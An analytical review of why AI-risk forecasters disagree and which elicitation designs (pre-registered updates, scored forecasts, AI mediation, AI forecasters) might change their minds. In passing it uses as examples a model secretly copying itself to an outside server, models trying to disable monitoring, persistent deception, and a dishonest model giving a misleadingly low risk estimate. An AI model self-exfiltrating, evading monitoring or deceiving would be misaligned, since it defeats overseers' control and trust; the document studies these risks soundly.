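In their bounded-rationality account of the tournament, Karger and colleagues attribute the stalemate partly to the fact that nobody will soon learn whether a forecast for 2100 was right. The standing panel's members converged on AI's impact while AI was visibly improving, which gives this explanation some support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly concludes that too few predictions about human-level AI have resolved to check anyone's calibration, and that experts will probably go on disagreeing until such AI either arrives or clearly fails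 to.

The tournament's two groups agreed about natural extinction risks such as asteroids, even though feedback on those forecasts is also slow. So something other than slow feedback must start a disagreement, though slow feedback can keep it going.

Quick feedback doesn't reliably end disagreements. Scholars in adversarial collaborations usually have joint data, but they often don't change their beliefs. One reason they gave in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* was strong evidence for their original hypothesis. Each side still weighs the results of a shared experiment against everything it believed before.

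The arrival of human-level AI might not settle the dispute about catastrophe either, even though people would then know who had been right about the technology. When the tournament's participants assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, the two groups' estimates of extinction risk still differed sixfold.

### Loyalty and selection

In 2023, each group's best short-term crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds; outsiders had much less influence. Another short-term question asked whether at least 40% of a panel of evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek things like self-preservation and resources. The answer would not have changed the concerned group's median forecast and would hardly have changed the sceptics' median.

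Loyalty could produce this pattern, because changing your mind on an issue your friends and colleagues care about can hurt your relationships with them. Rosenberg and colleagues think a more likely cause is the sensible habit of trusting people whose reasoning you know well. One result from the tournament counts against simple tribalism. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks to humanity, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. People who opposed the AI safety movement out of loyalty to a rival camp would be unlikely to have done that.

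People's social circles also affect who takes part in these studies. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. These meetups may make people worry more about AI, and people who already worry are more likely to go.

To see how much this could matter, take an extreme case in which everyone who had attended a meetup gave a higher estimate than everyone who hadn't. Attendees would be 42% of the experts, so the median expert would be someone who hadn't attended, but would be among the most worried seventh of the non-attendees. The median superforecaster would be close to the middle of the non-attendees. Individual estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude, so this could produce an eightfold gap between the medians even if the non-attendees in both groups had identical views. The real effect is probably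 smaller, since attendance doesn't sort people so neatly. (The 42% also covers experts in every field, and the share among AI experts may have been different.)

Selection would also help explain the gap on engineered pathogens, another of the movement's main concerns. It can't explain why individuals barely changed their minds. It also can't explain the size of the gap in 2023, because the organisers chose those two groups for their disagreement.

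Skilled forecasters can also be very worried about AI. Samotsvety, a group of generalists with excellent forecasting records, estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, based on the views of thirteen forecasters and assuming that no other catastrophe happens before AI systems of the kind Carlsmith described arrive. The tournament's superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a takeover might leave nearly everyone alive, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of the twelvefold difference. Several of the concerned participants in 2023 also had strong public records on short-range questions.

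Good forecasters who look at the problem therefore don't always arrive at a low estimate. But Samotsvety's figure doesn't show that the tournament's superforecasters were wrong, because thirteen people who chose to work together may have selected one another for their outlook, much as meetups may have selected the experts for theirs.

### Formats and meanings

The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public. The median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds instead of a percentage and included examples of small probabilities. Either change could be responsible. Most people presumably don't have a probability of extinction in mind before someone asks for one, so the format of the question influences their answer.

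Superforecasters are far more used to small probabilities, and their agreement with the experts about natural causes suggests that they don't choose such numbers at random. But even a practised forecaster has little evidence for choosing between 0.01% and 0.0001% for an event that has never happened. It seems safest to read an extremely low estimate as "far below 1%" and put little weight on the exact number.

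The ratio between the two sides depends heavily on these numbers. If the median sceptic in 2023 had finished at 0.5% instead of 0.12%, the concerned group's odds would have been about 50 times the sceptics' instead of 208 times, but the gap would have shrunk only from 19.9 to 19.5 percentage points. The claim that the two sides differ by a factor of hundreds is therefore much less secure than the claim that one side thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility and the other doesn't.

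Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, can also produce high estimates, but it can't have created the gap unless the AI experts were much more susceptible to it than the superforecasters. Both groups had the same background notes from the tournament, so an anchor in them should have pulled their estimates together. The notes listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. The experts' first median for extinction was 6%, which is suspiciously close to that figure, but the superforecasters' first median was 0.5%.

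People may also interpret the same question differently without noticing. In 2023, participants had to say how worried they would be if, for example, the US government required safety tests for AI. One person might consider only what the tests would achieve, while another might also consider what had gone wrong to make the government require them. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered both, but the wording allowed either reading, and the two readings could move a forecast in opposite directions.

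Differences in meaning explain why studies reach different results, such as the Delphi panel's 17% and the tournament's 0.35% for 2030. They explain disagreement within a study less well. The tournament's two groups disagreed despite sharing a very detailed definition of an AI catastrophe. When the 2023 organisers asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity instead of existential catastrophe, the ratio between the groups' odds fell to about 47, but the gap in percentage points grew to 31.

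### What better procedure could remove

Organisers can do most about formats and ambiguous wording. They can ask the same question in several ways, check what participants took it to mean, and discard differences that depend on the phrasing. They can also give opponents more time together, although the 2023 exchange suggests that this alone achieves little.

Organisers also have some control over selection, since they can recruit participants by a rule that doesn't depend on whom they know. This would change the measured gap without changing anyone's mind. If the tournament's organisers had drawn their AI experts at random from the whole field, the experts' median estimate might have been closer to the superforecasters', but an expert who thought extinction 20% likely would still have thought so.

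Organizers have limited control over feedback. They can choose questions that resolve sooner, but the answers won't change the views about 2100 of a participant who sees no connection. They also can't tell participants whom to trust, and they shouldn't try if each side has good reasons to rely on its own peers.

No procedure can give people the same starting points. Discussion can sometimes correct a fact that a starting point rests on, as it did for the concerned participant who looked again at how other human species died out. But someone who compares AI to electricity and someone who compares it to a new species can agree on every fact about both and still disagree about which comparison fits. The choice of comparison probably accounts for more of the remaining disagreement than any flaw in the studies. No experiment has tested this directly.

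## Which elicitation designs could change minds

If the two sides disagree mainly because they start from different comparisons, no procedure is likely to bring them to full agreement. Organisers can still try to change people's credences, make those credences more accurate, or help someone decide what to do while the experts disagree.

These aims can conflict. A good speaker can move an audience away from the truth, and a Delphi panel that drifts to the middle can give a minister one tidy number while hiding a disagreement the minister needed to know about. No design that researchers have proposed or tried looks strong on all three aims:

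| Design | Moving credences | Improving accuracy | Helping a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates written down before safety tests | Yes, if the result is surprising | Mainly by exposing inconsistent answers | Yes |
| Scored forecasts of AI behaviour | Hardly | Yes, about current systems | A little |
| Panels that record why people moved | Hardly | A little | Yes |
| AI-moderated discussion | Yes, on other subjects | Unknown | It may hide disagreement |
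| Belief and plausibility values | Hardly | Unknown | Yes, with care |
| AI forecasters | Only if people trust them | Yes, at short range | Yes |

### A talk that moved newcomers

In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the audience's views before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded.

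The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
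| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.) The correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38. Only two experts changed their estimates, so the experts' average could easily have fallen by chance. The four groups had begun with similar estimates, so an hour of shared discussion created a difference between newcomers and experts.

The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The researchers also asked about familiarity only afterwards, when people who had just learned a lot might have rated their earlier knowledge lower. The pattern is still believable, because people who have heard an argument before have already had the chance to react to it. The 2023 sceptics had typically spent 80 hours on the project, so a format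 that moves newcomers by 12 points may do nothing for them. The result also doesn't show that the newcomers became more accurate, since an equally good talk by LeCun might have moved them just as far in the other direction.

### Writing down the updates first

Organisers could make a surprising result harder to explain away by asking both sides to write down, before a named safety evaluation, how much each possible result would change their credence. An independent judge accepted by both sides in advance would then rule on which result occurred. Christiano wrote down how he would update for the Olympiad, but a safety evaluation could test something much closer to the dispute.

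Suppose evaluators will test whether a new model, in a realistic copy of its developer's network, secretly copies itself to an outside server and keeps the copy running for a week. A sceptic who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.12% agrees that this behaviour would be 30 times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. A concerned participant who puts the probability at 20% says it would be only 3 times as likely, having half expected such behaviour anyway. If the model does it, the sceptic's probability rises to about 3.5% and the concerned participant's to about 43%.

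What should happen if the model passes also depends on the probability each person gives to the bad result. Suppose the sceptic gives it 2% and the concerned participant 30%.

| | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 208 |
| The model copies itself | 3.5% | 43% | 39.4 | 21 |
| It doesn't | 0.05% | 10% | 10.2 | 221 |

After the bad result, the ratio between their odds is a tenth of what it was, but the gap in percentage points has doubled. They still disagree on the number, but they may now agree on policy. If a government would impose an expensive safety rule when it thought the risk was above 1%, the sceptic would have advised against the rule before the test and the concerned participant would have advised for it. After the test, both would advise for it, even though their estimates are further apart in percentage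 points.

The good result, which both participants think is more likely, helps less. It halves the concerned participant's estimate, but the two would still give the government opposite advice.

Written updates also let organisers catch answers that can't all be true. If a result is 30 times as likely in the first case as in the second, its probability in the second is at most 1 in 30, since no probability exceeds 100%. A sceptic who thinks the first case is very unlikely therefore can't give the result more than about a 3.4% chance overall. If the sceptic says 10% and also accepts a ratio of 30, the organisers can point out the inconsistency before anyone sees the result.

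Experts are willing to tie their estimates to specific tests. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, also asked how safeguards would change the risk, so a policymaker can see in advance what the experts would recommend after a bad test result.

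No study of AI risk appears to have checked whether people keep to updates they wrote down. In the 2023 exchange, some answers changed a great deal when people had an hour instead of ten minutes, which is some reason to doubt that they would. Organisers could ask each question twice, some weeks apart, and use only those with fairly stable answers. They should also ask separately what people would conclude if nobody reacted to the result, because a bad result is evidence of danger but may also frighten people into reducing that danger, as James, one of the 2023 sceptics, expected.

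This design requires perhaps only a few hours per participant and a fee for the judge. If it fails, the most likely reason is that the test results are unsurprising. Participants might write down how they would update on ten tests, see the results, and end up about where they began.

### Scoring forecasts of AI behaviour

Organisers could also score both sides on how well they predict the behaviour of new models, such as how often a model will try to disable its monitoring. These scores are meant to identify better forecasts, and Cooke's model could use them to weight the experts' judgements.

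The easiest way to score well might be to repeat the previous model's published rate, so organisers should subtract the score this would earn from each person's total. They could also ask about change, because the two sides disagree over whether good behaviour will last as systems become more powerful. For example, whenever a developer gives a new model much more freedom than its predecessor had, organisers could ask whether its rate of bad behaviour will be higher or lower.

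If the concerned group expects a rise in 60% of such cases and the sceptics expect one in 40%, then rises in 12 of 20 cases would favour the concerned group by about 5 to 1. This assumes that the cases are independent, but successive models from one company aren't.

Even excellent forecasts of model behaviour would cover only part of the dispute. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time and advocate using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. But experts still don't know how society would respond to a deceptive model, or how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to a model.

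Evaluators already run many of the necessary tests, so the main difficulty would be getting developers to keep the results secret until both sides have made their forecasts. The most likely problem is that both sides will make the same predictions, as Christiano and Yudkowsky often did.

### Recording why people move

The standing panel had produced 1.7 million words of reasons by the time of its launch report. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. So even if every expert adopted the same forecast, about half of the variation would remain. A decision-maker who hears only that experts disagree may wrongly assume that one of them knows the answer.

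The reasons people give for a forecast don't necessarily explain why they later change it. Some of the changes in the panel's answers about 2040 were probably noise, and we can't tell from the published averages which were real changes of mind. The much smaller 2023 exchange was more informative because participants explained why their views had changed.

Organisers would do better to ask participants for a fresh answer first, then show them their old one and ask what changed. Participants could name an event, an argument, a mistake they had corrected or a different reading of the question. Showing the old answer first would encourage people to repeat it, which was a risk in the Delphi study because the organisers filled in earlier answers. The organisers could also withhold other people's reasons from a random half of the panel to measure how much those reasons persuade people. This would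 be a useful check on participants' own explanations, since people often don't know why they changed their minds.

However, the panel would take a lot of expert time, about 250 hours per survey with 339 experts spending 44 minutes each. It might also record years of small changes that have little to do with misalignment, unless the organisers repeat the question about catastrophe as consistently as the others.

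### Letting an AI run the discussion

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
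2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32, that try to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election using these predictions.
4. Members see the leading drafts, vote on them and criticise the winner, and the system produces a revised set for another vote.

The process took about 15 minutes per question. More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward. The first statements represented majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave minority opinions extra weight.

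The system looks for statements that people will endorse, which is a poor goal for a dispute about probabilities. Both sides of the 2023 exchange could endorse the statement that AI might do great harm and deserves careful testing, even while one side's odds of catastrophe remained about 200 times the other's. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams wrote a list of such statements without such a system. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related criticism that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself.

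Organisers could instead use the second model to help find the summary of each side's position that the side itself would rank highest, then give that summary to the other side. This would help with the step that Yudkowsky and Ngo left until the end. Organisers could also use the model to search for statements that the two sides would rank most differently, which might be good candidates for cruxes. Nobody appears to have tried either approach on AI risk.

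Later projects have moved away from drafting a consensus. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), some participants talked to a chatbot for seven minutes before a group discussion of a political question, such as police use of facial recognition. The chatbot asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, but gave no opinions. Other participants answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

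The trial had 1,173 American participants in 391 groups of three. Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than discussions after the video on an index of how well people justify their claims and treat opposing ones. The average chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. The benefit came from groups with members on both sides. The same language model ran the chatbot and graded the discussions, although the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements. People who used the chatbot also tended to change their opinions before the group met, while the others changed theirs during the discussion.

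A seven-minute conversation with a chatbot would add little to the cost of any forecasting study. But participants in the 2023 exchange already summarised their opponents' views in moderated calls, so more thoughtful discussion alone is unlikely to reduce the disagreement much.

There is better evidence that AI can change minds when it supplies facts. In the experiments behind *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, even among those who distrusted AI or had already heard the counterarguments. The effect was about as large in related work where people believed they were talking to a human expert. In experiments during elections in Canada and Poland, AI canvassers were much less persuasive when researchers stopped them from making factual claims.

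Conspiracy theorists are often wrong about checkable facts, whereas the two sides on AI risk mostly know the same facts and disagree about what follows from them. Similar conversations would therefore probably move them less. They might still correct particular errors, as happened with the concerned participant who had misjudged how other human species died out. But an AI can argue either side, so both sides would need to approve its instructions. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read and reply. That may help a government consult thousands of citizens, but experts can't learn from arguments that only their representatives receive.

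### Belief and plausibility

Lohn suggests that part of the disagreement comes from asking for a single probability. Suppose you have seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

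Applied to AI, an expert divides 100% between certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Two people can have very different probabilities and the same Belief. Lohn gives this example, using rounded estimates from the two groups in 2023:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
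| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

These two would agree about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think the real groups differed in this way, because the concerned group had positive reasons to expect catastrophe. But a single probability can't show such a difference, and Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

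This costs two extra questions, and it could help an official who has to decide between paying for more research and acting now. Combining the answers is harder. Lohn describes Dempster's rule, which discards the part where two experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, and Yager's rule, which counts the contradiction as ignorance. Both are for experts with independent evidence. For experts who have studied the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works rather like an average. Here is what they do to the final medians of 0.12% and 20%:

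| Assumption about the rest of each person's 100% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.02% | 20% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 20% | 100% |

Dempster's rule gives a lower probability of catastrophe than either side does, because both sides think catastrophe unlikely and the rule treats their estimates as independent evidence against it. Researchers who have read the same papers aren't independent, so logarithmic pooling seems the most defensible method. Lohn accepts that such strange and varied results are an important shortcoming.

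An official would do better to look at each side's answers separately. The answers are hard to score, because even a catastrophe wouldn't show how strong the evidence for it had been. Anyone who doesn't want to be wrong can also assign nearly everything to ignorance. As of May 2026, Lohn hadn't seen anyone try the method on AI risk.

### AI forecasters as a third party

AI systems now forecast well enough that the two sides might treat them as an outside opinion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test of mostly short-range questions. One of them, from Cassi AI, scored above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

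In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems partly copy the market prices included in their instructions.

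Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, looked into this. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price in front of them and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The human forecasters could see the prices too. But there is no useful market price for a catastrophe in 2100, because nobody could expect to collect the winnings. (Systems that can search the web would probably do better without a price than these baseline models did.)

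More recent contests also point to near parity between AI and human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier. The new margin could easily be due to chance, though four of the professionals still ranked above every bot. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

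That month the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains, four leading models do their own research every week and give probabilities with short reasons. These were their first median forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, next to the human experts' medians from May and June:

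| By | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 also differ, at 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts that assumed AI abilities in six months would reach the top quarter of each model's forecast range. Under that assumption, the forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

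There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional forecasts. Forecasting whether one thing causes another is even harder. To study it, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

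AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and AI appears to have solved one in September. If the models underestimate the pace of progress, they may also underestimate the risk of catastrophe. But a short-range forecasting record can't show whether a model or a superforecaster is right about what goals a superhuman system would have.

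### Would either side defer?

Many of the 2023 sceptics were superforecasters, whose authority rests on their forecasting records, so they might find it awkward to ignore a machine with an equally good record. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a few top superforecasters say they are no longer confident of beating the bots. Deferring to the models would mean accepting a much higher estimate, since the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the models give 12.3%. But they could justify not deferring. Superforecasters in Good Judgment's account argue that ForecastBench favours AI for reasons that have little to do with real forecasting ability, and that AI struggles where data are sparse, as they certainly are for human extinction.

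The concerned group has a different reason for doubt. All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a low estimate should do little to change the mind of someone who fears that advanced AI will deceive people, because a dishonest model could give one even if the danger were large. A high estimate from a company's own model might be more persuasive, though a sceptic could say that it merely reflected worries in the model's training data.

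A forecast's reasoning may do more to change minds than the forecaster's reputation. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues that public forecasts need reasoning convincing enough to move people who have staked part of their identity on a position. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows one way to present that reasoning, placing forecasts and explanations from three AI companies beside forecasts from human experts and the Metaculus community. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster de Neufville, who works with one of those companies, thinks a lone probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would change that; an AI can answer hundreds of such questions in an afternoon.

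A government could also use AI forecasts without persuading either side. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving forecasting models read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of specific disasters within one to twelve months if the developer went ahead, and these estimates would trigger regulation. The two sides would only need to agree on the trigger. But AI has done worse on conditional forecasts like these, and the proposal depends on trusting the models that the concerned group is worried about.

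The Forecasting Research Institute expects to have, within a few months, a better measure of how well AI models make conditional forecasts. To find out who would defer to the models, organisers could ask members of both camps before then to write down how far they would move towards the models' estimates if the models matched the best superforecasters, and how far if they didn't.
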